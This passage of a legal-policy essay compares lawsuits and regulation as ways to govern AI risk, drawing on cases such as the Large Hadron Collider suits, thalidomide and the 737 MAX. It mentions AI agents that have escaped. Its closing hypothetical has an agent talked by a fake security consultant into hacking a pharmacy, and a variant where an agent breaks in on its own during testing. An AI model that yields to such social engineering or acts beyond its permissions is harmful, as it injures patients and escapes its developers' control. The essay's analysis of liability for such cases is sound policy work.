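To prevent an irreversible harm, a court would have to order the developer to stop. A claimant seeking such an order in federal court needs standing, and for a future injury she must show that it is "certainly impending" or that there is a substantial risk of it. Federal courts have sometimes accepted quite small risks. In 2006, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, although each member's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it was about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court could infer that two to four of them would develop cancer.

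That reasoning doesn't work for extinction. If a model has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone, it will almost certainly harm no one in the group, however large the group is.

A plaintiff with standing must still show that irreparable harm is likely. In 2008, in a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a possibility of such harm is not enough. Extinction is irreparable, but very few people would say that releasing one model is likely to cause it.

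State courts can be more flexible. In 1981, the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and dig up the waste, although nobody had been hurt yet. The majority thought serious harm was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it should have to be for a court to act. A claimant would need this principle against an AI developer.

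### The end of the world in court

Judges have already faced claims that a machine could destroy the Earth. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it would create a black hole or other object that would consume the planet. Physicists at CERN, which runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

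The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 without deciding who was right, because American funding for the collider was too small a part of the project to bring it under the environmental law that Wagner and Sancho relied on. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing because he had only a "speculative fear" of future harm.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year but came closer to addressing the substance of the claim. It held that a claimant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the alleged harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. Without such a rule, anyone could stop any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

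Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought that courts should do better. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argued that the usual weighing of costs and benefits doesn't work when an experiment might end humanity. A judge who multiplies even a tiny probability by the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might ever live will always side with the claimant. Deferring to the experts means the claimant always loses, because the only people who understand the experiment are usually the ones who want to run it.

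Johnson proposed that judges examine how far they can trust the safety argument, which they can do without understanding all the physics. They could ask how well established the underlying theory is, whether the scientists have made similar mistakes before, and whether the careers of the people who declared the project safe depend on it. He noted that the case for the collider's safety had changed. Physicists first said that it could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and later that any danger would already have shown up in dense stars.

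Simple arithmetic supports this approach. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study is badly wrong, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. A judge may be better able to assess that possibility than to check the physics. The judge would still have to decide how large a chance is too large, because Johnson's method doesn't set a threshold.

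AI claimants would have better evidence of danger than Wagner did. The collider's physicists said it was safe, whereas Trout cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. A claimant could quote that estimate to a judge, but it covers AI as a whole, and the judge would need one for the specific model in the case.

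The groups that asked for an injunction against five AI companies in November 2026 can also point to agents that have already escaped, so their fear is less speculative than Wagner's. But the Ninth Circuit also rejected his case because an American court had no power over the collider and could not have stopped it. The groups may face a similar problem, since a California court can give orders to five American companies but not to a developer in China.

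## Do regulators do better, and how can regulation and lawsuits be combined?

A regulator can act without waiting for a claimant, and it does not have to show that a disaster is likely. If a company needs permission to sell a product, the regulator can withhold permission until the company shows that the product is safe. But regulators can fail in the same ways as courts, by blocking a harmless product, allowing a harmful one, or deciding too late.

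### Thalidomide

In September 1960, Merrell, the company that made Bendectin, asked the FDA for permission to sell the sedative thalidomide. Germans had been taking it since 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days started again each time Merrell sent more data. She kept doing this for over a year.

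In early 1961, she read a British doctor's letter about patients who had developed nerve damage while taking thalidomide. She then asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She didn't know that it caused birth defects, and nobody made that connection publicly until late 1961. By then it had injured roughly 10,000 children around the world. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, some of whose mothers had taken samples that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors.

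Kelsey succeeded mainly because Merrell had the burden of proof. She objected because of a different side effect, and she did not have to prove even that one. A claimant would have needed an injured child and evidence that the drug had caused the injury. In Germany, the criminal trial of the manufacturer's staff began in 1968 and ended in 1970 without a verdict.

Caution also has drawbacks. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists attribute part of the fall to other causes. The death of a patient while a good drug awaits approval rarely causes a scandal, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

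The FDA also approves drugs that turn out to have serious risks. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that it approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert, although companies withdrew only three. The FDA didn't necessarily err in approving these drugs, because a drug with a new warning may still be worth taking, and some risks are too rare for any trial to detect.

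### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could also refuse permission, but it relied on Boeing for information about what it was approving. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software used data from a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

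The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aeroplane, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing first told the agency that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it gave the FAA still used the old figure. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing that Boeing had extended the system to work at low speeds.

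A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

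Delegation does not always fail. In the ten years before the second crash, accidents on scheduled American airlines killed one passenger. But those airlines mostly flew designs that engineers had understood for decades. Delegation failed on MCAS, a new feature that few people outside Boeing understood, and in that respect AI models are more like MCAS than like the rest of the aeroplane.

Lawsuits did not expose the design's flaws in time either. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages, so no jury had to decide whether the design was defective. Much of what the public knows about MCAS came from journalists and congressional investigators.

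### Why regulators depend on companies

Regulators often end up serving the companies they oversee. Economists call this capture, and it can happen without corruption. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that officials in a complex technical field constantly meet the same companies, which know more than the officials do, so the officials find it hard not to defer to them.

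Dean Ball, a policy researcher, also worries that other lobbies, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers whose incomes AI threatens, could press a central AI regulator to protect them. A rule requiring a pharmacist to approve every change Ruth Calder's agent makes might protect patients, pharmacists' jobs, or both.

Hiring independent experts may not solve the problem, because there are few of them. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers, and their organisations can test a model only if its developer lets them. Claimants looking for expert witnesses have the same difficulty.

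Courts have some protection against capture. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company would find it harder to influence judges in fifty states than to influence a single agency. But companies can lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits, and they have often done so.

Regulators can also be short of money. Ball gives the example of the agency that enforces American limits on exporting AI chips, which has old computer systems and too little money even though both parties support the policy. But Ball concedes that the British and American governments managed to recruit capable people for their AI safety institutes.

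### Judges review regulators too

Technical disputes can still end up in court under regulation, because companies can challenge an agency's decisions. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

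Courts still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as how toxic a chemical is. Congress can also still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly. Suppose a new law told AI developers to take "reasonable precautions." After *Loper Bright*, a judge would ultimately decide what that phrase covers. If the law instead told an agency to decide which precautions are reasonable, the judge would mostly check whether the agency stayed within its powers and explained its decision.

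The ruling therefore weakens agencies that apply old statutes to AI more than it would weaken one that Congress created to regulate AI. Even then, Congress would have to foresee which powers the agency will need. When the Court heard the herring cases, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress cannot see far ahead.

A few days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held that a company can challenge a federal rule for up to six years after the rule first injures it, however old the rule is. So a start-up could challenge an AI safety rule that every older company had accepted. Judges could already overturn rules before 2024, as they did with the EPA's asbestos ban, but companies now have more ways to challenge them.

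### What lawsuits uncover

Discovery can reveal what a regulator missed, as it did with Toyota's software and DuPont's PFOA. The ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars is an even clearer example. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. The road safety regulator considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

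Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued, and their engineer compared her car's ignition switch with a new one from a parts shop. The new one had the same part number but a longer spring mechanism, which held the key more firmly. Someone at GM had fixed the switch without recording the change, so investigators who compared older and newer cars could not tell why the older ones were worse. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

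The Meltons' lawyer had a reason to look closely at one car, while the regulator had thousands of complaints about hundreds of models. Regulators and claimants search differently, so a company is less likely to keep a defect hidden from both.

But the public may not learn what a claimant finds. In April 2013, the Meltons' lawyer questioned a GM engineer under oath and presented evidence of the change. The family settled confidentially that September, and GM did not announce the recall until the following February. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had let the parties keep health and safety information secret in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product cases over twenty years. A law could require companies to send such evidence to the regulator even when they settle.

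Hindsight also distorts what lawsuits reveal. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Discovery can make this worse, because a developer's engineers may write down many worries about a model, and after an accident the claimant's lawyer will show the jury the one that came true.

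### Three positions on AI

The argument over AI is partly about how much weight to give each of these weaknesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives, and then to give companies a reason to obey the rules and exceed them. Weil would put liability at the centre, because developers now impose risks on other people without paying for them. Ball wants tort law to play a small part in governing how companies develop frontier models, because it leaves the first technical standards to judges and juries, who have no particular expertise.

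They agree on more than this suggests. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and defrauded people. Weil accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for openly released models and to protect models from foreign governments' hackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law adapts faster than rules do.

One disagreement is about who should estimate the risk. Weil would leave it to developers, who know their models best, and make them pay for any harm that results. A regulator would have to guess earlier and with less information, so some of its rules would be too strict and others too lax.

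Van der Merwe and colleagues reply that the most optimistic developer will then decide for everybody. Suppose releasing a model would cause $1 billion of expected harm and earn its developer $600 million. Five developers estimate the harm at $400 million, $700 million, $1 billion, $1.3 billion and $1.6 billion. Their average estimate is right and four of them hold back, but the first releases the model even if it expects to pay for all the harm, because it still expects to make a profit of $200 million. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would help if insurers assess the risk themselves.

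Another disagreement is whether developers should be liable for misuse. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Nobody can sue the phone company because a caller defrauded them, and Ball thinks that making a developer liable for everything people do with intelligence would make it liable for almost all human activity. The comparison is imperfect, because a phone company does not help plan the fraud, while an AI model could, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries protected from this liability are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history supports Ball's proposal to exchange liability for regulation, but not removing liability without adding regulation.

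Ball and Weil also disagree about whether liability changes how companies treat catastrophic risks. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball says the evidence suggests it has only a weak effect, because managers tend to ignore extreme losses. Weil thinks damages for near misses, together with insurance, would force managers to consider such losses.

None of the three proposed systems exists. Weil compares existing regulators with a liability law that no legislature has passed, and Ball compares existing juries with private regulators that nobody has founded. This makes each author's proposal look better than it might prove in practice.

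Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since moved further towards regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging, and that it will become "increasingly untenable" to rely mainly on penalties imposed after harm occurs.

### The rules that apply now

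The existing rules mostly require companies to describe and report their own safety work. The table shows the main ones for frontier developers.

| | What it requires | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15m if that is more |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report the gravest incidents within 15 days | $1m per violation |
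| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with reports within 72 hours | $1m, or $3m for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor, and set internal standards | None |

For a company with Meta's revenue, the maximum European penalty would be about $6 billion, while California's would be less than three minutes of revenue. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework, so a developer could comply by promising little and keeping that promise. No official has to approve the framework or the model.

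Both state laws focus on catastrophes. Ramakrishnan notes that they cover models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. They would not cover an agent that ignored a dose change.

The EU AI Act covers many more uses of AI, but its broader rules are running late. Frontier developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. AI built into products like medical devices could have until August 2028. Its main reason was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were not ready, which is the kind of delay that critics of regulation expect.

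President Trump has tried to stop American states from going further. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. But only Congress or the courts can override those laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were passing more of them six months after the order.

Two drafts in Congress would override state laws in return for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), this bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. The other is the Senate draft that would let the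 government block unsafe models. Stan reported in September that developers could challenge a block in federal court, and that the senators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. The senators had not yet published the draft's text.

Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI in general). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. Each will form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and will have minimum internal standards by January 31. The companies also agreed to aim, but did not promise, to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. The commitments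 set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord is better than no outside check, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor's income will therefore depend on the company it checks, as it did for Boeing's delegated employees. The auditor also has no power to keep the product off the market, as the FAA does.

In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios.

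The charge is plausible, because a company that can pay for evaluators and wait three months may benefit if its smaller rivals cannot. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and Ball, who is generally sceptical of central regulators, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. A company's interest in a rule is also weak evidence of whether the rule works. Much would depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether the requirements increase with a developer's size.

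### How each system changes the other

Even weak rules can matter in court, because breaking one can help to prove negligence, as the California claimants hope to show against OpenAI. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this applies to statutes meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Calder could not rely on a breach of SB 53, which covers catastrophes, not medication errors. If a statute required agents to confirm medical changes, her case would be much stronger. She could show that the developer had skipped that step, and would not need to hire an expert to argue about what a careful developer does.

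Voluntary promises can also affect a lawsuit. If six leading developers all have outside auditors, a seventh without one will look careless to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that developers have promised governments that they will guard against models that behave criminally, and that those promises may have reduced the pressure for regulation. He argues that courts should therefore stop developers from denying that they owe the public that care.

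Breaking a rule hurts a company in court more than obeying one helps it. Compliance is usually evidence of care, but the jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. A legislature can make compliance a full defence. In 1996, Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved, unless the company had deceived the agency. Michigan repealed the law in 2023, after it had stopped patients there from suing over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks.

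Ball proposes a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Developers could choose to have a government-licensed private body certify their safety practices and audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a developer over harm caused by users' misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient bodies.

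Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection removes the incentive to do more than the standard requires, which could stop safety practices from improving while researchers still know little about them. Ball suggests a version that would partly address this problem. For harm above some threshold, such as $500 million, courts would only presume that a certified developer had been careful, and a claimant could try to prove otherwise.

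Preemption can block a lawsuit altogether. Whether it does can depend on how thoroughly the regulator reviewed the product, as the Supreme Court's decisions on medical devices show. In 1996, the Court let a woman sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older model, a review that took about 20 hours on average. In 2008, it blocked a claim over a catheter that had been through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours. But a year later, the Court allowed a claim over a fully approved drug, because the statute on drugs, unlike the one on devices, had no clause displacing state law and the company could have strengthened its warning.

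The device cases suggest that an AI developer should be shielded from lawsuits over a risk only if a regulator has properly examined that risk. The worst combination would be a federal law that displaced state claims but required little checking, because victims could then rely on neither a regulator nor a court. In Lawfare, the law professor Catherine Sharkey proposes keeping both, with close regulatory review before release and product liability afterwards.

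Rules can also create evidence for lawsuits. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, although this is one of the rules the Commission wants to postpone. Under SB 53, incident reports go to a state agency and are exempt from public records requests, but a claimant can still ask the developer for the underlying documents in discovery.

That gives developers a reason to write down as little as possible. Aviation has a partial solution. The agency that investigates American air crashes publishes its conclusions about probable cause. Claimants can't use those reports to win damages, but they can use the facts that investigators gather. This makes companies more willing to cooperate while still giving victims' lawyers evidence to work with. Similarly, federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. Calder's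 developer could therefore add a confirmation step after her injury without letting her use it as proof of negligence.

### One attack under each system

Suppose a thief poses as a security consultant and persuades an AI agent to break into a pharmacy chain's computers. The thief locks the prescription records and demands a ransom. The chain closes for four days and loses $30 million in sales. Eleven patients miss their medicines and suffer injuries, with damages totaling $10 million. The thief has $50,000. Two months before the agent's release, an outside tester had warned its developer about this trick.

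Under present American law, nobody had to approve the release. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report either, because eleven injuries caused by a human's misuse are too few to count as a catastrophe. The patients could sue for negligence, but they would first have to persuade a judge that the developer had a duty to guard against criminals. States might well disagree on this, as they do for gun manufacturers. If the case reached discovery, the tester's warning would be very strong evidence. The pharmacy chain might recover nothing, because most of its loss is purely financial.

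Under van der Merwe and colleagues' proposal, a regulator could have required the developer to fix the weakness before release. If the developer ignored the rule, it would face a fine, and the violation would help the patients prove negligence. If the developer obeyed and the thief found another trick, a jury could still decide that it should have done more. All this depends on the regulator seeing the tester's warning or finding the same weakness in its own test.

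**Under Weil's strict liability**, the developer or its insurer would pay the $10 million no matter how careful the developer had been, and might also owe punitive damages if the same trick could have shut down hospitals across the country. A careful insurer would have asked for the tester's report before agreeing to cover the release.

**Under Ball's safe harbour**, a certified developer would normally owe nothing. The patients could share the thief's $50,000, or about $4,500 each. They could recover money from the developer only if it was grossly negligent or reckless to ignore the warning, and a jury might well find that it was. The private regulator might have caught the problem, but with one audit a year it could easily have missed a warning that came two months before release.

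Suppose instead that the agent had broken into the pharmacy on its own during the developer's tests. Ball would then let the patients sue too, because the safe harbour covers only misuse by users. SB 53 would require a report within 15 days, since a model out of its developer's control had injured people. The patients would still have to prove negligence under every system except Weil's, but the developer would not be immune under any of them.
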